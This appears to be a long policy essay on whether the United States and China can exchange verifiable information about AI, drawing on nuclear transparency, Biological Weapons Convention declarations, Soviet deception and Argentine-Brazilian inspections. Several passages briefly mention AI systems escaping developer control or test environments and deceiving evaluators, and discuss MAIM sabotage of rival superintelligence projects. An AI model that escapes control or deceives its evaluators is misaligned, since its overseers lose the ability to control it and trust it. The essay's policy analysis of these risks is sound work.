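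The same disclosure can therefore endanger a small nuclear power much more than a large one. Suppose an attacker who knew where every missile was could destroy 95% of them. A state with 4,000 missiles would have 200 left, but a state with 200 would have only ten. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has rejected a standard reporting form for all nuclear powers on similar grounds, saying it would strengthen some countries' advantages while weakening others' security. The ministry added that China "doesn't have over 5,000 nuclear weapons to display".

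China's November 2025 arms-control white paper, published by China Daily, says each country should decide voluntarily what to reveal and that openness about intentions and policies matters most, but a rival cannot inspect intentions. Liang (2026) reports in *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* that the white paper promised to keep China's forces at the minimum its security required, while American intelligence alleged that a third of the silos at China's new bases already held missiles.

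The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control* links China's readiness to discuss reducing nuclear risks to its confidence that its arsenal is secure. If so, China's objection should weaken as its arsenal grows.

How much inspectors would learn also depends on a state's political system. Coe and Vaynman compare a country with a free press and civilian-owned factories to one where the army owns the factories and the government controls the press. Inspectors would learn little in the first country that was not already public. In the second, they might discover corruption, economic trouble or dissent within the army, all of which the government wants to hide from its own people as well as from foreigners.

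In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold thinks China can spy on American AI laboratories more easily than the United States can spy on Chinese ones. American laboratories have poor security, while leading Chinese companies work closely with a state that faces few restrictions on surveillance. Washington might therefore learn more from an equal exchange of information than Beijing would, an advantage that American sceptics rarely mention.

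They worry more about copying. On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of copying American models through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. They also alleged that the companies had used resellers to get around regional restrictions, probably with the Chinese government's awareness.

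CISA's acting director said Chinese AI firms' campaigns targeting US models "threaten to close the gap" with American companies, according to MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models*. Beijing called the accusation "groundless", The Straits Times reports in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

Part of the accusation is hard to reconcile with the models' release dates. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 first appeared. The accusation makes sense only if it covers later versions of R1 or V3.

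Even if every detail in the advisory is right, the companies copied by sending requests to products American companies were selling. Washington would have had this problem even if it had refused every transparency agreement. A rival also could not train a model on a notice that a laboratory had started a large training run. The advisory is a much stronger argument against publishing research, which would give Chinese companies the methods as well as the answers.

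Each government can also see the other's safety proposals as an attempt to gain an advantage. In a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development of the most advanced AI and for measures to preserve the American lead, such as blocking chip sales to China. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that Beijing was likely to consider such a proposal's competitive effects as well as its safety benefits.

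### Disclosure that misleads

A state can use disclosure to deceive. Arnold suggests that China might release false information to make its AI programme look less advanced than it was, because a rival that underestimated the programme would have less reason to sabotage it. Dodge, whose study covers older technologies, finds that adversaries of the United States have ignored treaties that became inconvenient. The best-known example is the secret biological weapons programme that the Soviet Union ran while it was a member of the Biological Weapons Convention.

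Accurate information can still mislead. DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million surprised people in 2025 because it was so low. The three American agencies call the figure misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the data that they say DeepSeek acquired by distillation. Readers who took it as the full cost would have concluded that a country could compete with very little money.

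American companies may soon mislead people too. The agencies advise them to alter their models' answers subtly when they suspect distillation, to make the copies less useful. If a company mistook a foreign safety researcher for a copier, the researcher might draw the wrong conclusions about how its model behaves.

A rival can also use honest disclosures to make accusations. If an American laboratory reported that one of its models had broken out of a test, Chinese officials could cite this as proof that American companies were reckless, much as Russia used the BWC to press its allegations about Ukraine. But rivals also accuse each other of withholding information. At the same United Nations committee where Shen defended ambiguity, an American representative complained that China had not fully disclosed its nuclear modernisation.

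### Spying and the threat of sabotage

Sceptics think a state should rely on what it can find out and do for itself, which still leaves room for treaties. Coe and Vaynman found that most Cold War agreements between the superpowers limited only weapons that each side could monitor on its own. In the 1920s the British Admiralty was confident that it would soon hear "from one source or another" if another country started building a battleship. Dodge does not expect Washington to stop negotiating, but wants a "red team" to challenge the assumptions behind its positions.

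AI is much harder to watch than a shipyard, and a state that found a dangerous project might have little time to respond. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety in the US, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). If one state tried to dominate the others through superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They might start with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. If every state expected this, none would have much reason to try.

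The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War nuclear stand-off. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, so it requires weapons that can survive one. Under MAIM, a state instead acts first to stop its rival from gaining a decisive weapon. Hendrycks and Khoja add that MAIM's threat can deter even if nobody could prove who carried out the sabotage. In its simplest form, MAIM needs neither a treaty nor the rival's consent.

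*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists some precedents for this kind of sabotage, including Allied attacks on Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and later cyberattacks on the programmes of Iran and North Korea. They are not very reassuring, because none of them shows how a nuclear power as strong as China or the United States would react if its rival attacked its most valuable industry. Germany was already at war with the Allies, Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with, and North Korea built its bomb despite the sabotage.

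Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. A state that gave up its project to avoid sabotage would lose roughly what it would lose if it carried on and its rivals sabotaged it successfully, so it might as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage could still push a determined rival towards safer methods, and that the rival would have to spend money on defences instead of research. If it built up defences while refusing to negotiate, other states would at least know that they were dealing with a hostile power. These benefits are more modest than preventing superintelligence.

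States making the threat also have to specify what would provoke an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest an "intelligence recursion" as the trigger, in which AI systems develop the next generation of AI without human researchers. MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, by David Abecassis, objects that MAIM's limits are unclear and that nobody can monitor them. It also argues that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that rivals would have months or years under most projections, and that states could set an earlier limit if they had better information about each other.

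Arnold thinks the lack of such information is MAIM's main weakness. Intelligence agencies can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter just as much, and DeepSeek's progress surprised senior American officials in January 2025. China might also buy many chips for an ordinary cloud-computing service, which American analysts could mistake for a race to superintelligence. Spies who got close enough to tell the difference could also steal the research, so the rival would have trouble knowing whether they were there to monitor it or to steal from it.

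High stakes make mistaken attacks more likely. Suppose a state expects to lose 100 if its rival achieves superintelligence first. Bombing the rival's data centres would certainly stop the project, but the attacker would lose 10 to retaliation. An attack would then be worthwhile whenever the state thought its rival had more than a 10% chance of success. If states attacked at that threshold and had judged the odds correctly, about nine in ten attacks would hit projects that would have failed anyway. If the expected loss were 1,000, any chance above 1% would justify an attack.

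Iraq shows how badly national intelligence can perform against a state that hides its work well. American agencies failed to discover how far Iraq's nuclear programme had advanced before the 1991 Gulf War. For years after the war, Iraq hid most of its biological weapons programme, which came to light only when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family dispute.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a race to superintelligence would be dangerous with or without MAIM, since frightened states would consider sabotage anyway. They want rivals to discuss their limits, agree on steps of escalation and allow inspections of data centres. They think governments now lack a reason to accept verification, and that the threat of sabotage would give them one. That may be true, but it means that the stable version of MAIM depends on co-operation, and that only the more dangerous version works without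 the rival's consent.

A state can also reduce the damage a rival could do. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the American AI industry and the systems around it more resilient, so that neither side feels it has to win an all-out race. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint instead of threatening preventive war.

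States can build resilience without anyone's permission, but resilience can conflict with Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which relies on AI projects remaining vulnerable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if developers protected their projects well enough against hackers and saboteurs, bombing would be the only threat rivals had left.

### Dangers that do not depend on who leads

The leader has much less reason to keep quiet about a danger that would hurt it as much as its rival. An AI system that escaped its developer's control could do damage in both countries, and so could terrorists who used AI to make a biological weapon. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang themselves warn that AI could make catastrophic attacks easier for small groups. China's official guidance on AI safety now mentions models that improve themselves, deceive evaluators or escape from test environments. Poe Zhao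 thinks uncontrollable agents and misuse by groups outside government are among the most practical subjects for talks.

Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, made a similar point about the incident channel that Washington proposed in September 2026. He told The Straits Times that the two governments could set it up without strategic trust, as long as they accepted that both were vulnerable. The leader would still give something away, since a rival would learn roughly what a model could do from a report that it had escaped. But the leader could leave out most of the technical details and still give a useful warning.

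Secrecy can also hurt the state that keeps it, by leading others to assume the worst. In 2002, American intelligence agencies wrongly concluded that Iraq was still pursuing weapons of mass destruction. According to Coe and Vaynman, the agencies relied almost entirely on presumption. Iraq had hidden its work so well in the past that the lack of direct evidence did not surprise them. By then, another Iraqi declaration would probably not have changed their minds, so disclosure may do the most good before a state has a reputation for lying.

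The table shows how far each sceptical argument applies to three kinds of disclosure in AI.

| Sceptical argument | Report of an accident | Notice of a large training run | Access to a laboratory's research |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leader expects its lead to last | Weak, unless the report reveals a new ability | Strong | Strong |
| The weaker side needs to hide its weakness | Weak | Moderate, because the notice hints at its computing power | Strong |
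| A rival will copy what it sees | Weak | Weak | Strong |
| A rival may stage what it shows | Strong if nobody can check the report | Strong if nobody can check the notice | Weaker, because inspectors can look for themselves |

The first argument comes closest to ruling out all disclosure, but only for a state that believes its lead will last. The second and third mainly count against deep access. But the fourth, the risk of deception, gives a state a reason to ask for more access, which makes copying easier. Sceptics are right that deception and copying are both problems, but solving one tends to make the other worse.

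James Andrew Lewis, an American policy expert who has negotiated with China, said at the Brookings Institution in October 2026 that arms control was not a suitable framework for AI. He thought the United States and China saw the risks too differently and lacked the data for such negotiations, and he suggested discussing standards and guidelines instead. Kyle Chan, a Brookings researcher, proposed "selective sharing", in which the governments would begin by sharing limited information about worrying incidents, some of it already public. Neither government would risk much, but the public information would tell the other little that it could not find out for itself.

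## Do unchecked declarations tell a rival anything?

Since 1987, members of the Biological Weapons Convention have been able to send one another yearly declarations describing their biological laboratories, but nobody is assigned to check them. These declarations are the longest-running test of whether disclosure can reassure a rival that knows it may contain lies.

### What members report

Members agreed on the exchange in 1986 to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions" about biological work, and experts designed the forms the following year. The exchange originally covered four subjects, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025). Members expanded it to eight in 1991. They revised it again in 2011, when they dropped Form D, on contacts between scientists, leaving the current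 six forms.

| Form | What the state reports | In use since |
|---|---|---|
| A | Research centres and laboratories; biodefence programmes | 1987 for laboratories, 1991 for biodefence |
| B | Outbreaks of infectious disease and similar incidents caused by toxins | 1987 |
| C | How it encourages scientists to publish their results | 1987 |
| E | Laws and regulations | 1991 |
| F | Past offensive and defensive programmes | 1991 |
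| G | Vaccine factories | 1991 |

Each declaration covers the previous calendar year and is due on 15 April. A state can tick "nothing to declare" or "nothing new to declare" on the cover sheet for any of the forms, so a declaration can count towards the yearly total while containing very little.

The treaty does not require any of this. *BWC confidence building measures*, a study of the system, reports that members disagree about whether they are obliged to take part or only encouraged to. Daniel Feakes, who heads the support unit, told members in August 2025 that the forms were "neither declarations nor a substitute for verification", according to a machine transcript in the United Nations' *Measures on confidence-building and transparency* (2025). Diplomats tend to reserve the word "declaration" for reports that a treaty requires, such as those under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Feakes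 added that the forms were not designed for judging compliance. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025), by the long-time BWC observer Richard Guthrie, likewise reports broad agreement that they contain too little detail for that.

The questions on the forms are also mostly those of 1991, because members made only minor changes in 2011 and have made none since. Russia wants to add a form for military biological work that a state carries out in other countries. This would mainly affect the United States, which Russia accuses of doing such work in Ukraine.

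### Who files and who reads

In no year before 2021 did more than half the members submit a declaration. Numbers have risen since.

| Year | Declarations submitted |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 106 |
| 2024 | 113, a record |
| 2025 | 108 by 12 September |

The BWC had 187 members at the end of 2024, so about 60% took part that year. The number of members that had never submitted a declaration fell from 62 in 2020 to 35 by August 2025. Feakes credits much of the improvement to training, which the support unit has given to people from 145 member states since 2022. He warned that voluntary donations pay for most of this work, and that participation could fall again if the donations stopped.

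A state can make its declaration public or restrict it to other members, and in August 2025 about 65% of that year's declarations were restricted. Rival governments can still read these, because nearly every country is a member, but academics and journalists who might notice a laboratory that had been left out cannot.

Few of the officials responsible for the declarations seem to read other countries' declarations regularly. At a workshop in late 2024, the support unit polled about 60 of the treaty's national contact points. Only 7% regularly read other countries' declarations, 34% sometimes did, and the rest hardly ever or never did. The poll was small and would have missed any intelligence analysts who read the declarations as part of their job. Of those polled, 77% thought members would benefit from discussing the declarations together, which they do not do now. *BWC confidence building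 measures* notes that no BWC body is assigned even to summarise them.

Researchers cannot easily tell how complete the declarations are, because they can identify an omission only if they learn about the missing laboratory from another source. But the support unit's work with contact points suggests that many omissions are innocent. Some of these officials have no legal authority to demand information from other ministries. In the poll, 42% had held the job for only one or two years, and about half felt they needed guidance or a lot of help. The support unit has also found that states interpret some of the questions differently.

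An innocent omission looks the same to a rival as a deliberate one. Guthrie describes a related dilemma in which simpler forms might attract more countries but contain less useful information, while more detailed ones might put countries off.

### What the Soviet Union left out

The Soviet Union took part in the exchange from its first year while running the largest biological weapons programme in history. Tens of thousands of people worked on the programme, many of them at Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that also developed real medicines and vaccines.

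The Soviet declarations listed laboratories that handled dangerous pathogens, including some that belonged to the weapons programme, and presented their work as permitted research. The original forms made this fairly easy because they covered laboratories, outbreaks, publications and scientific contacts, but not biodefence or past weapons programmes. Soviet officials could give a laboratory's correct name and address and conceal only its purpose.

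In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the programme from the inside. The declarations had not exposed it, and they had given the United States little reason to feel reassured. American officials had suspected a violation since an anthrax outbreak killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk in 1979. Soviet officials blamed the outbreak on contaminated meat.

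In May 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted that military work had caused the outbreak. That year Russia used the new Form F to acknowledge an offensive programme that had continued until March 1992, 17 years after the treaty came into force. It also agreed with Britain and the United States on visits to one another's laboratories.

Russia told the other members in August 2025 that it had taken part in the exchange every year since 1987, and that it volunteered more information than the forms required. If so, few members have participated more regularly. Yet Russia submitted false declarations for about five of those years, so regular participation is poor evidence of a state's honesty.

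### How little a clean declaration changes

Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival has a secret weapons programme. Suppose also that honest states always submit a clean declaration, meaning one that reveals nothing suspicious, while cheats do so 95% of the time and give themselves away by mistake the other 5%.

Out of 100 such rivals, 20 would be cheating. All 80 honest states and 19 of the 20 cheats would submit clean declarations. The chance that a state with a clean declaration was cheating would be:

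19 ÷ (19 + 80) ≈ 19%

The declaration has lowered the government's suspicion by less than one percentage point, because cheats and honest states are almost equally likely to submit a clean declaration.

Now suppose someone checks on the rival, perhaps by comparing its equipment purchases with its laboratories' known work. Suppose also that honest states pass this check 95% of the time and cheats pass 60% of the time. The table treats each piece of evidence separately, starting from 20% each time.

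| Evidence | Cheats, out of 20 | Honest states, out of 80 | Chance that the state is cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean declaration | 19 | 80 | 19% |
| Passes the check | 12 | 76 | 14% |
| Fails the check | 8 | 4 | 67% |

Although more than half of cheating states pass the check, passing still lowers suspicion of a state by about six percentage points, and failing more than triples it. If a state submitted a clean declaration and passed the check, the chance that it was cheating would be about 13%, provided the two results were independent. Nearly all of the reduction in suspicion would come from the check.

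Even so, a third of the states that failed would be honest, so a failure is a better reason to ask questions than to impose sanctions.

Years of clean declarations also provide little reassurance. If a cheating state had an independent 5% chance of giving itself away each year, five clean declarations would lower a rival's estimate of the chance that the state is cheating from 20% to about 16%. But later declarations are weaker evidence than the first, because a state can reuse a convincing cover story and officials who have lied successfully once probably get better at it.

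A government that begins with strong suspicions learns no more from a declaration. Roughly 52% of the countries suspected since 1915 had or probably had a programme. If a government took that as the chance that its rival was cheating, a clean declaration would lower its estimate only to about 51%.

### A record to compare with later evidence

Defenders of declarations can reply that a declaration that does little on the day it arrives, as in this example, might become useful years later, when a satellite image or a defector contradicts it. The discovery of a new laboratory proves only that the laboratory exists, unless the government had claimed to list all its laboratories and now has to explain why this one is missing.

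Suppose analysts search for undeclared laboratories and would find one in 30% of cheating states but only 3% of honest states, where the cause would be an official's mistake. Finding one would then raise their estimate of the probability that a state is cheating from 20% to about 71%. If careless record-keeping raised the rate among honest states to 15%, the same discovery would raise their estimate to only 33%.

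The support unit's training is therefore useful to rivals as well as to the countries that receive it. When honest states fill in their forms carefully, a discrepancy is better evidence of cheating, because it is harder to pass off as a common mistake.

The Soviet case only partly supports this argument. Inspectors or defectors could have compared what they knew with the Soviet declarations, and a state that lists its laboratories gives others a set of places to ask about. But Pasechnik's account would have been alarming even without the declarations. A false declaration adds evidence of deliberate deception, which makes it harder for a government to claim it misunderstood the rules.

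### Why costly disclosures say more

Scholars of international politics distinguish cheap talk from costly signals. Cheap talk is a statement that an honest state and a dishonest one can make equally easily. A costly signal requires the sender to give something up or take a risk. A rival can learn something about the sender from such a signal only if a cheat would have to give up or risk more than an honest state would.

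The effort that goes into a BWC declaration shows little about whether a state is honest. A third of the contact points in the support unit's poll spend more than two weeks preparing one, but a cheat can pay an official to do that work as easily as an honest state can.

Hosting foreign scientists in a biodefence laboratory for a year would be more informative because a cheat would risk exposure, though even an honest state would risk some of its secrets. Suppose 70% of honest states and 20% of cheats would agree. Agreement would lower suspicion from 20% to about 7%, and refusal would raise it to 40%.

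This works only if most honest states can safely agree. Britain between the wars and Iraq in the 1990s both had reasons to refuse inspection that were unrelated to hidden weapons. If such worries led only 30% of honest states to agree, agreement would lower suspicion to 14%, and refusal would raise it only to 22%. A high security risk from access therefore makes refusal both more likely and harder to interpret. Better shielding would help with both problems, because more honest states would agree and those that refused would have fewer excuses.

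Other states had another good reason to believe Russia's admission in 1992, because governments rarely gain from confessing that they broke a treaty. They had less reason to believe the accompanying claim that the programme was over, which was in Russia's interest whether or not it was true. The US State Department has complained for years that Russia's later declarations do not document whether it destroyed the programme or converted it to peaceful use.

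Some members have tried to make disclosure more demanding by inviting other countries to see how they comply. Switzerland told the August 2025 meeting that these voluntary exercises had proved valuable. Guthrie reports that other members consider them a distraction from negotiating formal verification. Both views may be right, since a state that volunteers chooses what to show and when.

### The American proposal for AI verification

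In a speech to the United Nations on 23 September 2025, Donald Trump unexpectedly said his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that ...".

The United States had been reluctant to discuss verification since it rejected the draft protocol in 2001, so Trump's announcement at the UN surprised specialists. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) reports that Russia called the idea "brilliant". But *A very thin gruel, indeed* (The Trench, 2026), a post on a blog about chemical and biological disarmament, reports that Trump spent less than two minutes of his 58-minute speech on biological weapons and that the White House published no plan.

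Software could read some of the declarations that members neglect. States submit them in any of six languages, and the support unit's website already offers machine translation. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* suggests that AI could also find inconsistencies between years and compare declarations with scientific papers, patents, budgets and purchases. It might detect that a laboratory had suddenly stopped publishing. Analysts would review such leads, and governments could then ask the country concerned about them.

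None of this would show what happened inside a laboratory, and a country that cheated carefully could keep publishing harmless papers as cover. Biopreparat's real medical work, for example, would have supplied such software with plenty of innocent-looking material. The software would also have the most to examine in open, wealthy countries, so it might flag them more often than secretive ones. If it had access only to public declarations, it would miss nearly two thirds of all declarations. Member governments could avoid this by also running it on the restricted ones, but they would need to trust whoever operated it.

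False alarms would be common because weapons laboratories are rare. Suppose software examines 2,000 laboratories, five of which are secretly making weapons. It flags four of those five, along with 5% of the rest, or about 100 innocent laboratories. Only about one flag in 26 would be correct. That might be a good result for analysts deciding where to look next, but it would be far too unreliable for a system that announced violations.

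Georgetown Security Studies Review recommends using AI only to produce leads, with reasons for each, and giving the country concerned time to reply in writing. It proposes a voluntary one-year trial using declarations and public data. The organisers would judge the trial by whether declarations became more complete, how many questions the leads prompted and how many were resolved, how many countries took part, and whether users found it fair.

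Those measures would show whether the system was useful and acceptable, but not whether it could detect cheating. To test that, researchers could give the software old declarations from countries whose secrets later came out, along with the public information available at the time. The Soviet declarations would be an obvious choice. If the software rated them harmless, it would have failed an important test. If it flagged them, that would be only modest evidence that it could detect cheating, since newer models may have learned about the Soviet programme from their training data.

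Even such limited uses would need political agreement. At the August 2025 meeting, members discussed asking the support unit to compile factual information from the declarations. Switzerland wanted the unit to look for trends in the declarations' contents as well as count them. Iran objected to the use of open sources, but excluding them would rule out the comparisons that make AI most useful.

The American government gave more detail at an event in Geneva on 15 December 2025. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state responsible for arms control, listed several possible uses for AI, as The Trench recounts:

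- improving the declarations and helping states to complete them
- flagging research that might be dangerous
- monitoring supply chains, detecting biological incidents early and investigating who caused them
- screening orders for synthetic DNA, so that people with bad intentions cannot buy the ingredients of a pathogen

DiNanno said that AI might eventually support verification, but he did not mention AI when he returned to verification at the end of his speech. Several of his suggestions could reduce the danger from terrorists or careless researchers but would do less about a rival state. A government with its own laboratories may not need to order DNA from a commercial supplier.

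If software helped a state complete its declaration by compiling public sources, a rival with similar software could already have found the same information. The declaration would still commit the state to a definite account, which others could compare with later evidence, but only if officials had read it carefully enough to stand behind it.

Lucas Fluegel, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, agrees that AI cannot make up for the lack of verification. He thinks members should instead treat the speech as a political opportunity. The United States might fund AI tools for poorer countries to use in biomedical science and in preparing declarations, since this would also promote American technology. In early December 2025 he warned that the opportunity was already fading because nothing had followed the speech.

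American diplomats submitted no working paper on the AI system to that month's talks on strengthening the treaty, but they have since taken part in the wider debate about verification. At the February 2026 session they proposed that future talks concentrate on Articles I and II, which ban biological weapons and require states to destroy any they have, according to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Many other delegations wanted a wider scope. In August the Americans raised questions about wording on legally binding measures, according to Guthrie's daily reports in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The reports describe American positions on other subjects, including trust funds and the selection of scientific experts, but do not mention an AI verification system.

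## Can visits and formal questions hold a rival to account?

A declaration is worth more when a rival can visit the laboratories it lists and ask about the work there. Britain and the United States tried this with Russia in the early 1990s, and the arrangement collapsed within four years. Argentina and Brazil began inspecting each other's nuclear plants at about the same time and still do.

### What the visitors saw in Russia

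After Vladimir Pasechnik's defection exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme, George Bush and Margaret Thatcher confronted Mikhail Gorbachev with the evidence. In 1990 Gorbachev invited British and American experts to visit Biopreparat, the organisation Pasechnik had worked for. David Kelly, a British weapons inspector who took part in the visits, describes what followed in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002). He knew the visits well but saw them from one side, and the official reports were still secret when he wrote.

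Diplomats had to agree on which sites the team would see, how long it could stay and which vaccinations its members needed. The delay gave Soviet officials time to clean up the laboratories and prepare cover stories. When the team visited four institutes in January 1991, officials at Obolensk cited quarantine rules to keep it out of the plague laboratories and some of the chambers for testing airborne germs. At Koltsovo, technicians said they were working on smallpox, and senior officials then contradicted them. In Leningrad, the hosts said their enclosed milling machines were for grinding salt. Such machines can also grind dried germs into a powder fine enough to inhale.

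A Soviet team visited four American sites that December. It saw decaying bunkers and production equipment from the programme the United States had ended in 1969, and claimed the Americans were keeping a weapons capability in reserve.

In September 1992 the three governments agreed on a more formal process. Russia would open any non-military biological site at any time, and the Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that visits would include taking samples and talking to staff. A working group would first consider visits to military sites "on a reciprocal basis", according to an American statement published by FAS, an organisation of American scientists. The governments also planned to exchange information about past weapons programmes, help convert weapons plants to civilian use and station scientists in one another's laboratories. They did almost none of this because arguments about the visits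 took up nearly all their attention.

The first test was an inquiry that Boris Yeltsin had ordered into Pasechnik's old institute. In November 1992 a commission of senior Russian academics met there, with British and American observers. Kelly says the observers asked the questions while the Russians watched. The commission found nothing wrong with the institute's current work, and the observers left deeply frustrated.

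Visits to four more sites followed in October 1993 and January 1994. The visitors gave 24 hours' notice and a formal statement of what they suspected. By then the three governments had also agreed on rules to protect commercial secrets. These limited recording and sampling, and allowed managed access, which let hosts shield some of what they had. The rules did not define where a site ended. Two of the plants shared their grounds with other organisations that worried the visitors, and Russia treated each organisation as a separate site. The visitors could see those organisations only if they gave up another visit.

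Even so, at Pokrov, Berdsk and Omutninsk the visitors found large-scale production equipment in hardened buildings, chambers for testing airborne germs, and space for weapons-filling lines. Much of this was hard to explain as medical work, but Kelly concedes that it was not a "smoking gun". The findings confirmed what Pasechnik had said about the past but did not show whether Russia was still breaking the treaty.

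The visitors could judge Soviet explanations mainly because defectors had already told them what to look for. Kantajan Alibekov, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, took part in the early visits on the Soviet side, then defected too and confirmed that his colleagues had deceived the foreign team. Without the defectors' information, a visitor who was told that a machine ground salt would have had little evidence to check the claim against.

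### How the return visits became a dispute

Gorbachev's invitation had asked for nothing in return. By late 1990 Soviet negotiators wanted visits of their own, and reciprocity became a regular part of the process. In February 1994 Russian experts inspected two Pfizer sites, at Vigo in Indiana and Groton in Connecticut, and then a government animal-disease laboratory at Plum Island, New York. The next month they visited Evans Medical, a company in Liverpool.

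The Vigo plant had been set up during the Second World War to produce anthrax and fill weapons with it, and the Russians found its remains. Pfizer was so worried about its commercial secrets that Vice-President Al Gore had to intervene before the company would admit the Russians to either site. Kelly thinks the visits were unlikely to have harmed the company, but they alarmed the whole American drug industry. He considers that reaction one of the reasons the United States rejected the BWC compliance protocol in 2001.

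Evans Medical had a much easier time. It had packaged anthrax vaccine for British troops in the Gulf War, which explained the Russians' suspicion. Advisers from two British ministries helped the company deal with the Russians' requests, and Kelly says the company showed that it had never done prohibited work. One company's experience is slim evidence, but it suggests that preparation can prevent some of the alarm. Having relatively little to hide from competitors also helps.

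Kelly believes reciprocity damaged the process by drawing attention away from Russia and giving Moscow a way to make counter-accusations. He also admits that it kept the process going and probably helped Soviet officials persuade laboratory directors to let foreigners in. The United States and Britain wanted to investigate a suspect, while Russia wanted an exchange between equals. An agreement openly based on either aim might have worked better than one that did not choose between them. The agreement even left unclear whether Russia would host as many visits as each of the other two countries or as many as both combined.

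### Why the process stopped

The three governments turned to military sites in 1994. They discussed "Rules of the Road" that would limit each visit to two days and restrict which parts of a site visitors could enter. The Americans and British gave a confidential account of their own former weapons programmes. Russia gave one later that year, but it fell well short of their expectations. No British or American team ever inspected the Russian military laboratories, which Kelly considers the centre of the programme.

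Senior officials met once more, in London in October 1995. In April 1996 the Russian foreign minister, Yevgeny Primakov, wrote to the American secretary of state, Warren Christopher, who did not reply. By Kelly's account Russia was mainly to blame for the failure, but the United States and Britain had also lost interest. They had other business with Russia that was more likely to produce results.

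The agreement had no penalty for a bad answer. A host could give an absurd explanation or keep a door shut, and the visitors could only report this to their own governments, which they did in secret. In 1999 a British minister would not tell Parliament which sites the teams had visited, according to Hansard, the official record of its debates. Confidentiality protected the companies, but it also spared Russia most of the embarrassment that detailed public findings might have caused.

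Kelly credits the process with encouraging Yeltsin to admit the Soviet violation and with getting some equipment at Obolensk dismantled. Other plants switched to civilian work, though the collapse of the Russian economy may explain that just as well.

### How Argentina and Brazil came to inspect each other

Argentina and Brazil were competing for prestige and regional influence when their military governments expanded their nuclear programmes in the 1970s. Neither had promised to forgo nuclear weapons. *ABACC to the future* (Dunlap, 2022) traces how this changed. The two governments settled a dispute over dams on the Paraná River in 1979 and signed a nuclear co-operation agreement the next year. Elected civilian governments took over in Argentina in 1983 and in Brazil in 1985.

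The two presidents next showed each other the plants they had most reason to hide. In 1987 José Sarney of Brazil led a delegation to Pilcaniyeu, where Argentina had secretly built a plant to enrich uranium. In 1988 Raúl Alfonsín of Argentina led one to Aramar, the site of a Brazilian centrifuge plant. NTI's chronology lists a joint declaration for each visit. A president could not verify much on a tour, but each government had given up a secret and let the other's experts see roughly how far its enrichment work had progressed.

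From the mid-1980s, a joint group of technical specialists met every month, alternating between the two countries, to design a common system for keeping track of nuclear material. Sonia Fernández Moreno, an Argentine director of the agency that grew out of these meetings, told Dunlap that engineers came to trust one another before politicians did.

That agency is the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), which the two countries founded in July 1991. ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) describes how it works. Each country appoints two of the commission's four members and six of the secretariat's twelve, and the two top officials, one from each country, swap places every year. The hundred or so inspectors have ordinary jobs in the nuclear industry and join ABACC for particular missions. Each country's inspectors inspect the other country's plants.

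Inspectors weigh and measure nuclear material, compare the results with the operator's accounts, and check that a plant still matches its declared design. They also put seals on equipment and use surveillance cameras. A laboratory in one country may analyse samples from the other. In 2024 inspectors carried out 112 inspections and 61 visits to check plant designs, and ABACC found no evidence of a violation. The IAEA, which signed an agreement with ABACC and both governments in December 1991, also takes part in most inspections, so outsiders don't have to trust two neighbours to report on each other honestly.

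Argentina and Brazil accept the same rules, but an inspection in one country does not have to be matched by an inspection in the other. In 2024, Argentina had twice as many facilities under ABACC's control as Brazil, yet 15 of the 17 unannounced inspections took place in Brazil. Inspectors also spent 387 working days in Brazil, counting each inspector separately, compared with 156 in Argentina, largely because they had to watch the transfer of spent fuel from a Brazilian power station.

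### Checking centrifuges without seeing them

An inspector who works in the nuclear industry can spot a false explanation more easily than a diplomat, but could also learn more from a close look at a new centrifuge. Brazil deals with this by hiding sensitive parts of its centrifuges and letting inspectors measure the uranium.

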